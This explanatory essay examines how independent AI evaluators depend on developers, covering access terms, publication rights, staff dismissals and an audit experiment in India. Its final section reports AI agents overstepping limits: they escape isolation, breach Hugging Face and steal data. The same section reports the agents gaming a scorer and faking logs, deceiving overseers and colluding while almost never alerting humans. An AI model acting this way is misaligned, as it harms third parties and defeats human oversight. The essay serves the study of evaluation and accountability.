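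METR has so far kept its access despite criticizing AI companies, but nobody knows what it would have written if it had not needed that access. It left some unflattering claims out of the *Frontier Risk Report*, and Anthropic had a chance to edit METR's summary of its work on Claude Opus 5.5, although METR approved the final text. METR is better protected than most evaluators because a company that dropped it now would attract bad publicity, while a less famous evaluator could lose its access without anyone noticing.

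### Employees who talk to evaluators

Evaluators inside a company learn a lot from its staff, so their work also depends on whether staff feel free to talk. On 8 October 2026, three safety researchers published a letter urging OpenAI, which had dismissed them the week before, to keep working with outsiders. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, linked their dismissals to their contact with evaluators.

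Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that the company told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

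Balesni said OpenAI told him that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. OpenAI gave a different reason to the third researcher, Jasmine Wang, saying that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove her access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

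OpenAI says all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described in their letter, and that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. They declined to give details because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private. They also promised to continue with embedded evaluators, according to their statement, which is quoted at length in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

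The earliest report, in the Wall Street Journal, came closer to the researchers' account of what OpenAI had told them. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, says that unnamed sources told the newspaper the company had dismissed the researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. That is still an accusation of breaking the rules, and the public evidence doesn't settle whether they did, or whether OpenAI would have treated less critical employees the same way.

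The dismissals could harm evaluation even if OpenAI's account is right. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that somebody would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Evaluators learn less from their access if employees answer only the exact question they are asked. Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the affair as a pretext to pull back from METR. It had not done so by 16 November, when it named METR as one of its embedded evaluators.

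Signatories to the Forum's letter want evaluators to have candid private conversations with staff, but they demand protection from retaliation only for the evaluators. Written rules on what employees may tell an evaluator would help both sides. Employees would know what was safe to say, and a company that dismissed someone for saying too much could cite the rule.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether changing these ties makes reports more honest comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's environmental regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

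Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit an annual audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year to measure emissions. The system had plenty of safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

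The audit system did not work well. Plants and auditors told the researchers that an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were evidently not taking them. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put about half of them, 233 according to the research funder 3ie, under new rules with four parts:

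- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, set high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat some of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Each reading had a 20% chance of a re-check.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks.

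The other plants continued to choose and pay their auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the agencies re-checked a random sample of these plants too, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty under both sets of rules.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they presumably drew less attention than higher ones would have. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to do this, which would lower the rate to about 6%.

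Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time. When the researchers compared each of these auditors' reports under the two sets, the improvement remained. So the new system did not work merely by bringing in more honest people.

The researchers also measured pollution at all the plants about six months after the last audit visit. Average emissions from those under the new rules had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much emissions vary) relative to the others. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

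The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They have some weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. They also caution that the findings may not apply to other industries or countries.

### What carries over to AI

The experiment's most relevant finding for AI is that the same Gujarat auditors produced far more false reports when the plants could choose and pay them. People often defend an evaluator by citing its staff's sincerity, or attack it by citing where they used to work, but these auditors' reports changed with the rules they worked under. The old safeguards of certificates and limits on repeat business also failed, and they resemble much of what people now propose for AI evaluators.

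The experiment's random assignment of auditors is harder to transfer to AI. Gujarat had a large pool of auditors who did roughly the same job, whereas AI evaluators are few and specialised. A random draw does little if only one or two organisations can do the work. It could even make evaluation worse by assigning a biology test to an evaluator with no expertise in biology.

Evaluators also find it harder to stay independent because so few companies develop the most advanced models. An evaluator will soon have to work with the same developer again, whereas an auditor in Gujarat who annoyed one plant could go on to audit hundreds of others. The evaluator's staff may also want to work for the developer.

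Re-checks are less of a threat to someone who files few reports. Suppose an auditor falsifies ten readings, and each has an independent 20% chance of being re-checked. The chance that at least one of them is re-checked is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. At the same rate, an AI evaluator that slants two reports a year would face only a 36% chance that year. Raising that to 89% would require re-checking about two-thirds of all reports.

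An AI report is also harder to re-check than a pollution reading. The agencies in Gujarat could measure the same pollutant at the same spot and compare the result with a legal limit. If two teams of evaluators disagree about whether a model could hide bad goals, one of them may be biased, or they may have asked different questions. Re-checks are more practical for well-defined tests, if the company keeps the same version of the model available.

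The reform in Gujarat changed who paid auditors and who chose them. METR already takes no payment and depends on companies mainly for access, so a new payment system would not remove that dependence. The experiment didn't test dependence on access, because plants in Gujarat had to admit their auditor and the regulator could close a plant that failed to submit an audit. No AI company has so far faced a comparable penalty for turning an evaluator away.

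### Comparing the remedies

The easiest remedy for conflicts of interest is to disclose them. Epoch AI's *Our Funding*, for example, lists the research organisation's work for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This includes FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that OpenAI commissioned and Epoch AI uses to test models. Readers can then treat Epoch AI's results for OpenAI's models with more caution, but they have to guess how much more, and disclosure doesn't remove the conflict.

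Accreditation would give an outside body the power to decide who counts as an evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues want it to approve organisations for particular kinds of work, so that an expert on AI tutors couldn't automatically assess a model's hacking ability. Several American states have started to set up such schemes, but there are no agreed standards for judging whether an AI evaluator is competent. Certificates alone are also not enough, since Gujarat's auditors had them too. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore also have the body inspect some finished evaluations, chosen at random or because of high stakes or complaints, and let it order new tests at the evaluator's expense. These checks are the part of their plan closest to the re-checks in Gujarat.

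Pooled funding separates an evaluator's income from any one company's opinion of it. A voluntary pool would be fragile with so few contributors. If five companies paid equal shares and one left in anger, the pool would lose a fifth of its income. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what the company removes from its platforms, is an extreme case. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust, but the board still relies on the company to add more money. Kalkar and colleagues prefer compulsory fees, like those that US law requires public companies to pay to fund the body that oversees their auditors.

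They would also forbid paying evaluators more for a favourable verdict or for finding more failures. Anderljung and colleagues, by contrast, suggested rewarding teams that expose flaws. Such rewards encourage a more thorough search, but they also give evaluators a reason to exaggerate. The bonuses in Gujarat avoided this problem by rewarding accuracy, but checking accuracy requires a reliable second measurement.

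State evaluators don't need the companies' money. But OpenAI and Anthropic signed their agreements with the American institute voluntarily, so a company can still control access. A government that wants its AI industry to succeed may also not welcome a damning report. Low public salaries make it harder to recruit experts. Some state institutes also depend on richer ones. In a joint test of AI agents in 2025, Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models itself.

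The most direct way to limit a company's power to choose its evaluators is to have someone else assign them. Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, a committee would pick from qualified evaluators and rotate the work among them. The company could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked expertise, but it could not pick a more lenient one. Britain's financial regulator can already appoint a reviewer for a firm and make the firm pay. Doing the same for AI would require a law obliging companies to give the evaluator access. Until there is one, Anthropic could keep paying for evaluations but let a body it doesn't control choose the evaluators, and promise in advance to give access to whoever that body picks.

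## What evaluators may publish

Evaluators who take no money from a company may still have to keep the company's information confidential. Those who work inside a laboratory accept confidentiality rules before they start. The argument's fourth premise, that outsiders' findings become public, depends largely on what those rules allow.

### Evidence that is also a secret

The best evidence of a model's risks can also help attackers or competitors. A detailed account of a gap in a company's monitoring proves that the monitoring is weak, but an attacker can use the same account to get past it. This conflict mostly ends once the company closes the gap. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in ordinary software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw and publishes the details if the maker misses the deadline. A similar deadline could work for AI safeguards, but it wouldn't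 help with knowledge about biological weapons, which stays dangerous.

Trade secrets are harder to deal with because there is nothing to fix. For example, some evaluators test whether a model resists being shut down, but a model may do well only because its developer trained it to pass. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, John Steidley of Palisade Research has explained that outsiders can't tell whether this has happened without training data and evaluation logs, which companies are reluctant to show. Competitors would also like to see that training data. Someone familiar with evaluators' past dealings with the laboratories told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

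In October 2026, Anthropic proposed that evaluators see information the public can't and report their reasoned conclusions on the public's behalf.

METR had already done something like this in May, when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research, including the five passages missing from the public version. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected, among other things, to the small sample and coarse questions in a survey about how people used the model. Readers still couldn't see the five passages, but they learned that a competent outsider had read them and still found the report's support inadequate.

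In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should behave like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as they can, not just their conclusions. Her reasons are that nobody has a settled way to measure the risk of humanity losing control of AI, and that companies' claims about this risk are too imprecise to verify or disprove. If evaluators published their evidence, readers would still have to trust them not to lie, but could disagree with their judgement. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views.

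Cotra expects three benefits. Companies could learn from each other's safety work, scientists outside the industry could join the debate, and anyone with the expertise could judge an evaluator's work. The last benefit partly answers O'Neill's question about who audits the auditors, because a company would find it harder to get away with using a friendly evaluator if other experts could examine the evaluator's evidence.

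Cotra also wants other companies to learn enough detail to copy a rival's safety practices on their own systems, but companies say they fear being copied by rivals. She accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, for instance, included an appendix on its methods but left out the team's prompts and code.

### The comparison with bank examiners

UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners in the largest banks. The comparison is reasonable for access, but bank examiners publish very little of what they find.

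In the United States, bank examiners' reports and ratings are confidential. A bank may not reveal its own rating, even a good one. Regulators do publish formal enforcement orders, stress-test results for the largest banks, and ratings of how well banks serve their local communities. Examiners share most other criticism only with the bank. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the number at comparable banks. The public learned this a month later, when the Federal Reserve published a review of the failure.

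Regulators keep bank ratings secret partly because depositors might respond to a poor rating by rushing to withdraw their money, ruining a bank that could have fixed its problems. That concern mostly doesn't apply to AI. Confidentiality may also make a bank franker with its examiners, and the same is probably true of an AI company.

Secrecy is also easier to accept in banking because regulators who find a problem can order the bank to change its practices, fine it or remove its managers. The public has to trust the regulator, but supervision can work without publishing the examiners' reports. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, and no law entitles it to work inside the company. Its influence comes mainly from telling people what it found. If embedded evaluators had to keep the same secrecy as bank examiners but lacked their powers, they would provide neither transparency nor accountability.

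Anthropic's agreement with METR lets METR publish much more than a bank examiner could, but it doesn't give METR a regulator's authority. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, published in the online journal *Just Security*, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. By the standard of banking, publication rights alone can't create such oversight.

Jacob Krell of the cybersecurity company Suzu Labs makes a different objection in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established practice, while METR has six people at Anthropic. Krell expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents that employees receive and to leave some things unreviewed, but he still prefers having six people there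 to having none.

### From the September pledges to the October terms

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence".

In October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the discussions, that as recently as 5 October both companies had wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators working inside one laboratory could take its secrets to another. One source said the companies were discussing whether to have employees observe the evaluators at work and whether to bar anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any such ban evidently doesn't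 cover whole organisations.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of the company's discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

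These answers are consistent with much of what the sources described. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval over some evaluators' reports. OpenAI ruled out a veto over a whole report, but a company can also control a report by removing important passages.

Reuters had also seen a contract that barred an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the AI company's consent. Technology companies commonly impose such terms on firms that work with them, and the effect depends on what counts as confidential. The evaluator can publish nearly all its conclusions if the term covers only customer records and computer code, but the company can in effect veto publication if it covers everything the evaluator learns inside the company.

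One of Reuters' sources said that talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. On 14 October METR published its own proposal, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day Anthropic announced terms for METR that met much of this request.

### The agreements compared

According to Reuters, Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Only evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish. OpenAI negotiates separately with each evaluator. For METR, Transluce and Goodfire, the last two columns of the table give the standard practice OpenAI described to Reuters in October.

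| Evaluator | Access | Who approves publication | Grounds for redaction | May the evaluator disclose redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at Anthropic (lowest tier) | A narrowly scoped investigation | Anthropic | Anthropic approves the whole report | Only in text that Anthropic approves |
| Middle tier at Anthropic | More information than the lowest tier | The evaluator | Similar to METR's | Yes, and it may challenge them |
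| METR at Anthropic (highest tier) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | METR | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture | Yes, and it may challenge them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Agreed claims, models and periods, and staff whom OpenAI selects | Apollo, for its conclusions | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Yes, and it may explain their effect |
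| METR at OpenAI | One large training run, with its checkpoints and monitoring records | OpenAI says it seeks no approval over full reports | Confidential information | Yes, if they are major |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | As for METR at OpenAI | Confidential information | Yes, if they are major |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | As for METR at OpenAI | Confidential information | Yes, if they are major |
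| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI (July to August pilot) | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Both sides agreed to publish only a broad summary | Sensitive information | No |

METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest of these. According to UA.News, its six staff there have company laptops and office space, and Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment. METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and practices without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. It can also publicly disagree with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

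Anthropic's exclusion of model architecture could still matter a lot. METR needed information about architecture to establish in May 2026 that the most capable models couldn't reason at length without writing the reasoning down. An evaluator without this information would have to rely on Anthropic to say whether a future model still had this limitation.

SecureBio has much weaker rights. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and has already published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the current review.

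A report on biological weapons could contain dangerous details, which justifies checking it before publication and removing them, but not requiring approval of its conclusions. SecureBio also has an incentive to write favourably about Anthropic, because Anthropic will decide whether to promote SecureBio after reading what it wrote. Even if SecureBio ignores this incentive, someone who reads a favourable review can't tell whether Anthropic would have approved an unfavourable one.

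Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model learned by trial and reward. METR will also look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. It sets its own priorities within the limits of that run and the agreed access. METR and OpenAI also have a preliminary agreement for another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

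Goodfire's work has the least to do with public transparency. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and OpenAI describes its own researchers as the primary audience, although Goodfire will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work but is glad OpenAI is getting the help. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, mainly by informing OpenAI.

### The 61-page report

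The pilot in the table's last row, in which METR and Redwood attacked OpenAI's monitoring for three weeks, shows how little can reach the public. According to Reuters, their two researchers had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

The evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report of their findings. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, 72 days after the exercise ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions, although they had done so in some earlier evaluations. They said they expected more transparency in future.

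The pilot went well as a search for faults. OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability that affected the safeguards it uses, and that the findings helped it strengthen those safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published the summary.

The public learned much less. People know that the monitoring had flaws and that OpenAI says it has fixed them, but they can't tell how complete the fixes are. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) listed greater transparency about capabilities and risks among the aims of outside testing, but the pilot advanced this aim only slightly.

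OpenAI had an obvious reason not to publish instructions for evading its monitors, but that doesn't explain why the evaluators couldn't say that OpenAI had removed something. Disclosing that text was redacted rarely helps an attacker, and without that disclosure readers can't tell whether the summary is complete.

### Meta-transparency

Meta-transparency is openness about the limits of a report, including what the evaluator could not examine or publish. TecnoAndroid reports that Apollo Research considers OpenAI's permission to explain the conditions and limits of Apollo's work an essential part of their agreement.

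Six Apollo researchers will spend four months at OpenAI. Apollo will publish two reports, each listing the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

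Such a promise is hard to enforce because an unfavourable document can also contain trade secrets, so evaluators' right to report limits matters more.

Suppose a company has completed ten training runs, and a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that exactly one of them taught a model to hide its mistakes. An evaluator would recognise such a run from its records. The evaluator publishes only that it found no such run.

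If the evaluator saw the records of all ten runs, the reader can be sure that there was no bad run. If it saw six, chosen at random, there is still about a 9% chance that one of the other four was bad. If the company knew which runs were bad and withheld their records, the chance is still 20%, the same as before the reader saw the report.

The same sentence in the report fits all three cases. If the evaluator may add that the company withheld four runs and chose which ones, readers know that the chance is between 9% and 20%, depending on how far they trust the company. This addition keeps readers from assuming that the evaluator saw every run, and it reveals nothing else about the four.

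The evaluator can likewise tell readers when a company has refused a test outright, so that they can draw their own conclusions.

An evaluator can help readers more if it has seen the information it can't publish, because it can say whether that information affected its conclusion. For its March review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) read the unredacted version and tried to mark where its conclusions drew on nonpublic evidence. It also assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, including their scope.

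When readers can see only that a passage was redacted, how much they can infer depends on how freely the company redacts. Suppose one passage in five is damning and the company removes all of those. If it also removes 10% of the harmless passages, about 71% of its redactions hide something damning. If it removes 80% of the harmless passages, only about 24% do. Heavy redaction therefore makes each redaction look more innocent, which is one reason to insist on narrow grounds for redacting.

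Under an unusual rule in its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if it can independently establish the finding or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that staff had repeatedly removed alarming reasoning from the training data. Apollo could check the records of training changes, but if it found nothing there, it would need OpenAI's confirmation to publish the claim. The rule is partly reasonable, because one employee may be mistaken and OpenAI could fairly object to a report based on gossip. But employees may know things that nobody wrote down, and the rule lets OpenAI keep their substance out of a report by declining to confirm them. Readers would learn that OpenAI had declined to confirm something,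 but not what it was.

### Critics of OpenAI's agreements

Mowshowitz is pleased that in its November agreements OpenAI chose credible evaluators for valuable work without being forced to. But he says the agreements fall short of Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI presented them as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement it signed in late September, and Mowshowitz suspects the company is retreating from Altman's stronger pledge. He hopes the pilots will lead to the access Altman promised.

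Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, is harsher. It objects that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluators' teams and chooses which employees they may speak to. It also argues that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI give each evaluator different terms and very different amounts of time and access. OpenAI says it bases access on what each evaluation needs. This fairly answers the complaint about different terms, since Goodfire and METR are doing different jobs, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI should choose the interviewees.

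OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment will be less extensive than the one METR proposed in October. METR said in the proposal that people studying unreleased models should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as employees studying similar questions.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, criticised the rules on contact with OpenAI's staff. Evaluators may have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve management before talking to anyone else. They also cannot read internal Slack messages, where employees may discuss safety problems informally. Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, which relays NPR's reporting, adds that Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI employee, thinks the programme treats auditors as contractors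 hired for specific tasks.

OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila replied that there are no established industry standards for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time. Evaluators can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

There are no agreed rules, and NPR found that this leaves evaluators in a lopsided relationship with the companies. OpenAI did have proposals to consider, however. The evaluators had published their minimum conditions in September, and more than 200 researchers had signed them by the time Reuters reported on the negotiations. Anthropic had also given METR broader access a month before OpenAI announced its agreements.

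The restrictions on conversations and messages weaken meta-transparency as well as access. An evaluator can report that a company refused to hand over a document only if the evaluator knows the document exists, and evaluators often learn about documents from employees. If Apollo never hears about an abandoned experiment or an argument on Slack, it can't list either among the things it couldn't examine.

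## A test case: the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well two of its models could hack. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and offline, but many of them found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems and copied private data and code. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

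On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report on the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a 91-page report by two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, came out the same day. Because both reports describe the same event, mostly from the same records, comparing them offers a rare chance to see what outside investigators add.

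### What the companies disclosed

By late July, the public already knew that Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and that OpenAI had named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model as responsible (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported at the time that the agents had apparently been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. On 5 August OpenAI told a security conference about the message board the agents had improvised.

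In its August report, OpenAI also described warnings it had failed to act on. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to agents using an internal server as a message board during an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents' traffic took the server down, and OpenAI discovered that they had gained administrator control of it. The company rebuilt the server and resumed testing on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of those tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on these warnings.

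These are probably the most embarrassing facts about OpenAI's conduct, and OpenAI disclosed them itself. The outsiders could not have supplied them, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded its safeguards and its response to the incident. So a company's own account can contain important bad news, at least when the incident is already public. But readers have little way to check whether there were other warnings. The security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers, and readers know what it confirmed only from OpenAI.

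### What the outsiders added

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. Taking part was therefore normal for these models in this situation, rather than a fault in a few runs.

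Many agents took part even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One agent's reasoning ended with "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The researchers also searched for agents that had considered alerting a human. They found between three and six, none of which went on to do so.

The two reports give different main motives for the attack. OpenAI wrote that the agents were looking for solutions online and attacked Hugging Face to find or steal them. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to generate the answer to any task within hours of setting up the board. But the agents assumed in their reasoning that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained the wrong way. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool this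 scorer. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could simply have submitted their answers.

OpenAI also described attempts to deceive the scorer, so the accounts overlap, but the difference between them matters for preventing another attack. If the agents attacked mainly to get the answers, hiding the answers better would remove much of the reason to attack. It would do little to stop agents that already have the answers and are trying to deceive whatever checks their work.

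The reports also seem to disagree about whether the agents altered the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. All the examples they found were small, obvious tests of the technique. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs its scorers or monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different logs. Wijk and colleagues couldn't resolve this before publishing because they had not seen OpenAI's report, although OpenAI had seen several drafts of theirs. Someone who read only OpenAI's report would probably conclude that the records were intact.

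Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noticed that OpenAI had left out the prompt it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues partly filled this gap by describing the instructions, which explicitly allowed each agent to use only one specified weakness in its target program and counted any other method as a failure. The agents were therefore breaking an explicit rule, and readers could not have been sure of this from OpenAI's report alone.

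### Six days and three sets of records

OpenAI originally planned for the researchers to spend two days on site. It then invited them back twice, for two days each time, mainly because of problems with the data.

| Visit | Agent transcripts available | What the researchers had by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | A draft report without confident conclusions |
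| 5 and 6 August | The same 285 or so | A better picture of the agents' reasoning, but from a minority of their activity |
| 15 and 16 August | About 1,300 in total | A chronology based on a little over 90% of activity on the board |

OpenAI had assembled the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. This was a sensible way to find the worst behaviour but a poor way to learn how common it was, because the search would tend to miss agents that used the board without attacking anyone.

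To measure what was missing from their transcripts, the researchers took 100 random messages from their nearly complete copy of the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Of the 15 messages about the attack, they could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 such messages, traced 25% of them, and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. When the researchers repeated their test on the final set of transcripts, they could link 99 of the 100 messages to an agent.

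OpenAI had earlier declined to supply a broader set because reconstructing it would take too long. The researchers had agreed to proceed without it if they could state clearly what was missing. In their second draft, they warned that they had seen only a minority of the activity, and five days later OpenAI offered the fuller set. Their right to describe the gaps probably helped, because without the fuller set OpenAI would have had to defend a report that openly covered less than a third of the events.

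Even the final data depended on OpenAI. The researchers could request records but could not search its systems themselves. They had one transcript from before 6 July and relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps from the ten days before that date. OpenAI had copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents gained control of the systems it ran on, so the agents could have altered the board before it was copied. The researchers thought this unlikely but could not rule it out. They also could not query the unreleased model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers' access to the model too.

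### AI agents did most of the reading

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read. Many were several million tokens long. If each had been only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, reading all 1,300 at 250 words a minute would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work.

The researchers therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the two models in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the researchers couldn't check most of it thoroughly. The researchers ran 12 searches across all the transcripts, but they didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of those searches. In a post quoted by Mother Jones, Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' work was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

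Some of the errors favoured the agents under investigation. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description. The AI that summarised the episode didn't mention that this was plainly deceptive. The researchers asked another AI to review the summary, and it suggested that the summary may have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because other agents on the board had approved it. Wijk and colleagues had no specific evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

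This weakness affects some of their findings more than others. People can read the messages on the board, so there is little doubt that it existed or that agents used it to plan the attack. Claims that something did not happen are much less certain. For example, the researchers found very little reasoning about hiding from humans, but that finding depends on a search by a model that might have missed such reasoning or concealed it. One of the model's other searches missed known cases of faked records. Repeating the searches with another company's model would have been a useful check, though OpenAI would have had to let a rival's system read its transcripts.

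### Credits, redactions and edits

The researchers took no payment from OpenAI, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI also decided how quickly they could use it. By the third visit it had raised the limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Without the increase, they could have analysed much less of the final set in two days.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, although the researchers' private report to OpenAI had more than 100. The researchers paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the unreleased model, which might have helped readers understand the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues stated on the first page that OpenAI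 had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they noted in the text. They had much more freedom to report redactions than the evaluators in the later monitoring pilot, who couldn't disclose them at all.

OpenAI commented on the drafts four times. The researchers made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Some of these changes may have improved it, since OpenAI's staff knew the systems and could correct misunderstandings. But a change of emphasis can affect what the public learns even if every fact stays in, because most people learn about a 91-page report from someone who has read only the beginning.

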